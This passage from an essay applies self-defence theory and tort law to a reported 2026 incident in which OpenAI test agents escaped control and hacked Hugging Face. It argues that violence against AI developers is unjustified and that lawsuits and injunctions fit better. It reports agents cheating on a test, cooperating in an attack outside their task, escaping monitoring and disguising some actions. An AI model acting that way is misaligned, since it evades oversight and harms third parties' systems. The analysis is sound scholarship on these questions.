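Two lawsuits followed in the autumn. In late September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company was responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The argument resembles the rule that an employer is liable for what an employee does at work. It could succeed without proof that any person was at fault, so a victory would not establish culpability.

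California's suit of 16 November addresses fault more directly. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers both recklessness, if OpenAI saw the signs and disregarded them, and negligence, if it failed to notice them. The state doesn't have to choose between the two because it is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. For the nuisance claim, it argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. No court had ruled on any of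 this when the state filed.

A claimant suing for negligence would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. American lawyers often use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand held that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The claimant's best evidence might be OpenAI's own statement that the monitoring it now has would have caught the agents in time. OpenAI could answer that the attack resulted from what it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and that a precaution that looks cheap in hindsight may not have seemed necessary at the time. The claimant might also struggle to recover anything, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss.

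Recklessness requires more than negligence. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person is reckless if he knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious to someone else in his position, and fails to take a precaution so easy that failing to take it shows indifference to the risk. A claimant would rely on the alarms of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI would argue that its staff responded in July, that the agents then used a different, unknown flaw, and that its leaders did not understand the significance of what the responders had found. The last point matters in California, where a company normally pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the wrongdoing or approved it.

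The legal test for recklessness is broader than Alexander's. A manager who knew all the facts but failed to see what they meant could be reckless under the *Restatement*, while Alexander would call him innocent. So a jury's finding of recklessness would not show that, on the culpability account, anyone had lost rights, unless the jury also specified what that person believed.

OpenAI's public defence is that California has singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's defence helps a little against a charge of negligence, because courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they can find a whole industry careless. It may hurt against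 a charge of recklessness, because it implies that OpenAI's managers knew about the problem.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had made 27 such incidents public. The allegation doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. It also matters when the company learned of the incidents, because OpenAI searched millions of old records after July, and an escape it discovered in September is not evidence of what a manager believed in June.

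### The break-in and the catastrophe

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack. Anyone at fault for it is at fault for an intrusion into other people's computers, and the harms proportionate to that fault might be fines, compensation, the loss of a job or a ban on certain tests. As with Felix and the pensioners, being culpable for this harm does not make a person liable to whatever harm is needed to prevent a much greater one.

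But people have also treated the attack as evidence about the greater harm. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes, and one of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. How far it should change a developer's mind depends on what he thought before and on how he reads it. Suppose he gave a 2 per cent chance to the idea that present methods will eventually produce models that permanently escape human control. If he thinks an attack like this was five times as likely if the idea is true as it was if the idea is false, his new estimate should be

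(0.02 × 5) / (0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. If he thinks the attack was equally likely either way, he stays at 2.

There is evidence for both readings. The agents had their safeguards off and were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce, by more than a hundredfold, a model's tendency to attack systems it should leave alone. But hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that they recognised as outside their task. METR also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

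A developer who moves to 9 per cent has been warned about catastrophe, and his next decision to train a stronger model needs a better justification than his last one did. A developer who stays at 2 per cent has been warned only about break-ins. Stronger isolation might be a full answer for the second developer, because he fears an agent getting out of a test. It is a smaller part of the answer for the first developer, who also has to consider what the model will do after it passes its tests and his company deliberately gives it internet access.

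## The soldier at the missile silo: limits on force against the blameless and the culpable

On the culpability account, a developer who sincerely misreads a warning keeps all his rights. Force against him may still be permissible, because a lesser-evil justification can permit harming a person who has done nothing to lose his rights. Alexander's most extreme example is a soldier.

A dictator tells his inner circle that he will launch a nuclear missile at the United States at noon. An American spy passes this on, and the president orders a special forces team already in the country to prevent the launch. The soldier due to man the silo starts his shift at 11.45. He knows nothing of the decision. But the regime has thoroughly brainwashed him into believing that the dictator is good and the United States is evil, and he will certainly launch the missile if ordered to. The team can't stop him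 once he is inside, so they plan to shoot him on his way in.

Alexander calls the soldier an "anticipated innocent aggressor". Unlike a careful driver whose car is out of control, the soldier has endangered nobody, and he intends no harm, so he is not liable. Alexander still thinks the team would be justified in killing him, because his death is a lesser evil than the nuclear attack. He adds that the team would not be using the soldier as a means, because they need him to be absent, whereas someone who pushes a bystander in front of a trolley needs the bystander's body to stop it.

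The justification depends on the number of victims. Alexander thinks that if the soldier were going to kill only one person, neither the victim nor a stranger would be justified in killing him first, though the victim might have an excuse.

It is less obvious that the soldier would be innocent if he launched. Alexander judges people by their beliefs about the facts and ignores their moral beliefs, so a soldier who launched because he thought Americans deserved to die would be culpable. Perhaps this soldier would make a factual mistake, assuming that the order was a response to an American attack, or perhaps the brainwashing has left him unable to think responsibly. Alexander doesn't say which.

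Because the soldier keeps his right not to be killed, his family could reasonably claim compensation for his death. Philosophers disagree about whether he may fight back, as they do about the workman on the side-track. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frowe thinks the workman may not kill the person who is about to turn the trolley towards him, because killing that person would not be the lesser evil. If she is right, the soldier may not shoot the team either, though nobody could blame him for firing at strangers who ambushed him on his way to work.

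### Can everyone plead duress?

Alexander's excuse for defenders, which he models on duress, covers only people who are in danger or whose families are. Human extinction would kill everybody, so nobody is a bystander to it. Someone who attacked an AI developer might therefore claim the excuse.

The claim fails on Alexander's own test. He asks how likely the defender is to be killed or badly hurt unless he uses force, and whether "a person of reasonable firmness" would have done the same. Deborah's victim could end the danger to himself by stopping her from pulling the trigger, but a person who attacked a developer would be in just as much danger from AI afterwards. Many people sincerely put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and they respond by campaigning, changing jobs or getting on with their lives. This is good evidence of what a reasonably firm person does about such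 a danger.

### What the silo case takes for granted

Such an attacker also can't use the team's lesser-evil justification. The team knows a launch is coming because a spy has reported the decision and the time. Nobody has a report like that about AI, and even the most worried experts can't say which model would cause a catastrophe or in which month.

Killing the soldier would prevent the launch only if nobody could take his shift. If another soldier were in the canteen, the team would have killed an innocent man to delay the missile by a few minutes. AI laboratories have many people who could take over. A company's methods are recorded in its files and known to hundreds of employees, and rivals in several countries are working on the same problems. If a developer were killed, the project would continue, probably in greater secrecy.

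The team at the silo can do nothing after the door closes at 11.45. AI development has no comparable cutoff. OpenAI stopped and restarted several projects in the summer of 2026, and courts, lawmakers and the company's own staff can still intervene in what it does next month.

Allhoff (2019) explains in *Self-Defense Without Imminence* that most American states allow defensive force only when the defender reasonably believes that it is necessary and that the attack is imminent. He adds that some states let people use force against an imminent attack even if they could have walked away. Allhoff would drop the imminence requirement where force is the only way to prevent the attack. The silo team satisfies his more permissive rule. Violence against AI staff would satisfy neither his rule nor existing law, since no attack is imminent and force is not the only way to reduce the danger.

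The case assumes the team has no milder option. If they could handcuff the soldier and drive him away, they would have to do that. A developer can be stopped by an order from a judge, a regulator or her own employer.

Finally, the team acts on the orders of an elected president who has an intelligence service to advise him and must answer for the result. Alexander does not discuss this, but it affects how far anyone should generalise from the case. Suppose 100,000 frightened people each consider whether violence would be justified, and each judges correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. A hundred will get it wrong, and they are the ones who will act. A person who becomes convinced that he has found the rare exception should therefore suspect his own judgement first.

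### Multiplying by eight billion

Felix, the developer who dismisses the danger, should read a report before ignoring it if he has any doubt at all, because even a small probability of extinction, multiplied by eight billion lives, is a large expected loss. The same multiplication may seem to justify killing. If a man thinks that killing a developer has one chance in a million of preventing extinction, the expected gain is 8,000 lives.

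This leaves out the chance that the killing would make extinction more likely. It could make companies more secretive, discredit everyone who warns about AI, or remove somebody who would have argued for caution. If the man puts that chance at two in a million, the expected result is a loss of 8,000 lives, besides the person he has killed. He cannot tell from what he knows which of the two figures is larger.

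The two uses of the calculation also differ in what people would lose. Felix would give up an afternoon to read, and a guess about a remote danger is a good enough reason for that. A killing, however, is certain to take someone's life. A lesser-evil justification requires the good to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and a guess can't show this if it might be wrong about whether the killing would do more good than harm.

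### Necessity when the person is culpable

The soldier is innocent, so one might expect looser limits on force against Nora, who believes her work adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction and carries on for the salary. Alexander is undecided. He asks why a woman should have to endure a beating from a culpable man if only deadly force would prevent it, and he notes that people may protect their belongings with electric fences and razor wire that could kill a thief. But he also suggests that the usual limits might apply in every case, because a defender can never be certain that an attacker is culpable.

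One of these limits is necessity. By Seth Lazar's definition, which Alexander quotes, an option is unnecessary if, compared with a less harmful one, the extra protection it gives the victims does not justify the extra harm it risks. The harms are "morally weighted", meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to anyone else.

Alexander imagines a victim who can defend his life with his fists, which will save him 25 per cent of the time, a baseball bat (60 per cent), a gun (90 per cent) or a hand grenade (almost 100 per cent). Each option is likely to harm the attacker more than the one before, and Alexander leaves open which is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that killing an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success is necessary if breaking his arm would work only 10 per cent of the time, but perhaps not if it would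 work 70 per cent of the time. So a defender may choose a harsher option, but only for a real gain in safety.

Violence against AI staff adds no protection, because the work would go on without the person who was killed. The killing is therefore unnecessary, however heavily one discounts harm to culpable people.

Whether defensive force is necessary also depends on other people's options. Suppose a man with a gun and a trained police officer both see somebody waving a knife at a stranger. If the officer is likely to disarm the attacker without hurting him, the man should not shoot. *Necessity and other-defence* argues that the necessity requirement covers the options of everyone trying to avert the same threat. A private citizen who fears a reckless laboratory is in the position of the man with the gun. Regulators and courts may be slow, but they can close a project, which killing one of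 its staff would not do.

Unnecessary harm is wrong even when the victim is a would-be murderer. Suppose a defender could save himself by blowing off one of an attacker's limbs but blows off all four. Quong thinks the attacker has a right to be rescued from serious harm when others can rescue him without much sacrifice, and that the defender violates this right by failing to spare the other three limbs. In *Rescue and necessity*, Joseph and Pummer (2023) reply that the defender violates a stronger right. Some philosophers think the attacker has no complaint of his own but still hold that the act is wrong.

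Resistance may sometimes be right even when it is hopeless, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of this differs from an attack on AI developers. A gang has surrounded Wayne and is about to kill him. He has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them but can't save himself. Many people think that he may shoot, and philosophers have explained this by saying that he defends his honour or protests against the wrong. But the people he shoots are culpable and are in the act of murdering him, and he has no other way to protest, while someone who is afraid of AI can write, march, vote or sue.

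### The Taser left at home

Necessity is harder to judge when a defender has given up his less harmful options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a victim who could stop a murderer with a Taser or a gun but destroys the Taser, so that he can now survive only by killing. Daniel Schwartz proposes in *Necessity historically considered* (2020) that a defender has to choose the least harmful means from the time he has good reason to expect the attack. If he passes up that option, he may no longer be able to satisfy the requirement. Schwartz still thinks that the victim may kill the murderer, as the lesser evil.

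Jonas Haeg rejected that explanation in 2025. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, he pointed out that the victim may kill several murderers to save himself, which can't be the lesser evil. Haeg proposes two standards of necessity. Only the defender's current options matter against a culpable attacker, but the options he gave up earlier also matter against someone who isn't culpable. Having given them up makes the force harder to justify but does not always rule it out.

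The proposal is attractive because it explains why a murderer can't complain that his victim left the Taser at home, while a confused neighbour who mistakes the victim for a burglar perhaps can. It would not justify attacking AI staff. An attacker has lawful options now, so the violence would be unnecessary even on the looser standard for force against culpable people.

### How much fault should count

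Defensive harm must also be proportionate. McMahan thinks proportionality depends on how serious the threat is, how culpable the person is, and how much harm it would take to stop her. The woman who pinches someone out of spite, for example, is liable to a slap but not to death.

Quong denies that culpability affects the amount of harm to which a person is liable. He would allow the man with the thin skull to use as much force against Doris as against her better-informed sister. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks the limit depends on the importance of the right under threat. He also argues that a threshold of culpability would produce odd results. If the threshold were low, barely culpable people would be liable to as much harm as the most culpable. If it were high, two people who were almost equally culpable could be liable to very different amounts.

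Alexander is not persuaded, and thinks that a rough threshold might make sense. McMahan's pinch case does not settle the matter, because the threat is as trivial as the fault, so Quong could also say that the woman is liable only to a slap. The two views differ when the threat is grave and the fault is slight, which could describe many AI developers if the danger is real. A culpability theorist would say that a developer's small fault limits what anyone may do to her, whereas Quong would not reduce her liability on that ground, if she were liable at all.

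The dispute makes no difference to violence against AI staff, because proportionality only sets an upper limit on harm that is already necessary.

Violent attacks also hurt other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who throws a grenade at his attacker and also hits an innocent bystander. McMahan has proposed judging the two harms separately. The harm to the attacker must be proportionate to what he is liable to, and the harm to the bystander must be the lesser evil. A laboratory employs cleaners and receptionists, as well as researchers who joined to make AI safer, and its staff have families. None of these people has lost any rights, and an attack that averts nothing does no good that could outweigh harm to them.

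A person who attacked developers would probably say he was defending humanity, but humanity has not asked him to. Several philosophers think that a rescuer needs the consent of the people he is defending, or at least that they must not have refused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jonathan Parry holds that a rescuer deciding whether force is proportionate must leave out the benefit to anyone who validly refuses his help. If four of five people in danger refuse to let someone kill for their sake, he may count only the benefit to the fifth. An attacker who thinks he is acting for eight billion people would have to leave out everyone who would be appalled by the attack, including many who share his fear of AI.

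### Two pairs of twins

Philosophers usually stipulate whether an attacker is culpable, but a defender has to work it out. Alexander imagines two pairs of twins hunting the same man. Pixie and Trixie are innocent, perhaps because a source they trust has told them he is a terrorist who must die to avert a disaster. Dina and Dana simply hate him. A stranger who knows all this, but not what any of the twins look like, sees a pair approaching the man with guns drawn. The stranger can either shoot both twins or do nothing and let the man die.

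If the twins are Dina and Dana, the stranger may kill them. If they are Pixie and Trixie, he would be killing two innocent people to save one, which Alexander thinks is arguably unjustifiable. Suppose the stranger thinks each possibility equally likely. If he shoots, the expected number of innocent deaths is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,

and if he does nothing it is also 1, because the man will die. So a count of innocent deaths favours shooting as soon as the stranger is slightly more than 50 per cent sure that the twins are culpable. But many people think that it is worse to kill an innocent person than to let one die, and on that view he has to be surer than that.

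Alexander doesn't say how sure the stranger must be that the twins are culpable. He argues that the level must be above 50 per cent, since otherwise the stranger would not even believe that they were culpable. The standard can't be proof beyond all doubt either, because some doubt always remains and no attacker could ever be treated as culpable. He and Ferzan first tried to answer the question in *Crime and Culpability*, where they suggested that when one person is attacking another, any chance that the attacker is culpable counts against him, so a stranger who intervenes should do so only on the victim's side. That doesn't help with two attackers, and Alexander complains that almost every other writer on self-defence has ignored the problem.

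A laboratory's staff would be much harder to judge than the twins. Felix sees no danger, Nora sees it and stays for the money, and the researcher at the next desk joined to make things safer. An outsider can't tell which is which, because their culpability depends on beliefs they may never have written down. To judge them, a court would want private messages, witnesses and each person's own account, none of which an attacker has.

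The stranger who sees the twins also knows that a man will die if he does nothing. Nobody who considers attacking a developer knows that, or has any good reason to think that the attack would save a life. The attack would be wrong even if the attacker could be certain that he had found Nora.

### Laws, injunctions and ordered pauses

Alexander groups self-defence with other measures that harm people or restrict their freedom to prevent future harm, such as preventive detention, restraining orders and gun control. Laws on AI, court injunctions and ordered pauses are measures of the same kind, so it is fair to apply the same limits to them.

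Legal restrictions pass the tests that violence fails. An order to stop training a model can avert the danger from that model, because it binds the company and therefore anyone who replaces the person in charge. The company loses money and time, but nobody is killed. And the government, like a health inspector closing a kitchen, seldom needs to know who is culpable. The problem of the twins becomes serious again only when the state wants to do something much worse to a particular person, such as imprison him.

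Lawful measures can still be unnecessary or disproportionate. Suppose a government can either order all laboratories to stop training their strongest models for six months, which would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or require stricter testing, which would lower it by 0.8 points and delay nothing. The pause would prevent 80 million expected deaths and the testing rule 64 million, a difference of 16 million. But if AI would otherwise bring forward cures that save 30 million people a year, and the pause delays all of them by six months, the delay would lead to about 15 million deaths (somewhat fewer if one allows for the chance that nobody survives to be cured).

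On Lazar's definition, the pause is then barely necessary. If the cures would save 40 million people a year, 20 million people would die because of the pause, and the government should choose the testing rule. The figures are invented, and real ones would be disputed. But the example shows that a milder measure isn't automatically the right one, and that patients waiting for treatment are among the bystanders a pause affects.

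Developers who have done nothing wrong might demand compensation if a government orders them to pause. A government that demolishes a house to build a road owes the owner for the house. But a factory owner usually can't claim the cost of a safety valve that the government made him fit, because he had no right to expose his neighbours to an explosion. Ordering a pause in a dangerous project is like requiring the valve. If the project turns out to have been harmless, the pause is more like demolishing the house, though few governments would want to pay.

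Haeg's two standards may matter most for governments. Suppose a state ignores the risks of AI for ten years, although modest rules would have dealt with them, and then finds that only a complete ban will work. Its neglect does not make the ban harder to justify against a culpable laboratory leader. But the state would need a stronger case for imposing the ban on a good-faith researcher who loses her career than if it had acted in time. It might meet this higher standard by paying for her retraining.

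Laws ultimately depend on force, since a manager who defies an injunction can go to prison for contempt of court. But force comes only after warnings, hearings and fines, and she can prevent it at any stage by obeying. The soldier on his way to the silo has no such choice, because he doesn't know that anyone wants him to stop.

Legal procedure also gives people time to tell a mistaken innocent about his mistake, as Alexander advises. This may not work with Felix, but it is more likely to work with Marta, the manager who knew only that there had been an outage. A regulator can show her the logs of her agents taking over the software store, and she may stop the test before anyone orders her to. She might also show the regulator that the logs were misleading and there was no danger, which she couldn't do if someone had already killed her.

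If she still intends to restart the test recklessly despite the logs, she is no longer innocent. Alexander and Ferzan hold that people may restrain a culpable aggressor for as long as he intends the attack. By the same principle, an injunction can last until the company shows the court that it has adequate safeguards.

When someone is dangerous only because he is under duress, Alexander recommends removing the source of the duress. A laboratory leader who races only because his rivals do is not under duress in the legal sense, but a similar remedy might work. In the earlier example of four racing laboratories, each leader stays in the race because dropping out alone would make things worse. An order that bound all four, and that each expected the others to obey, would remove that reason.
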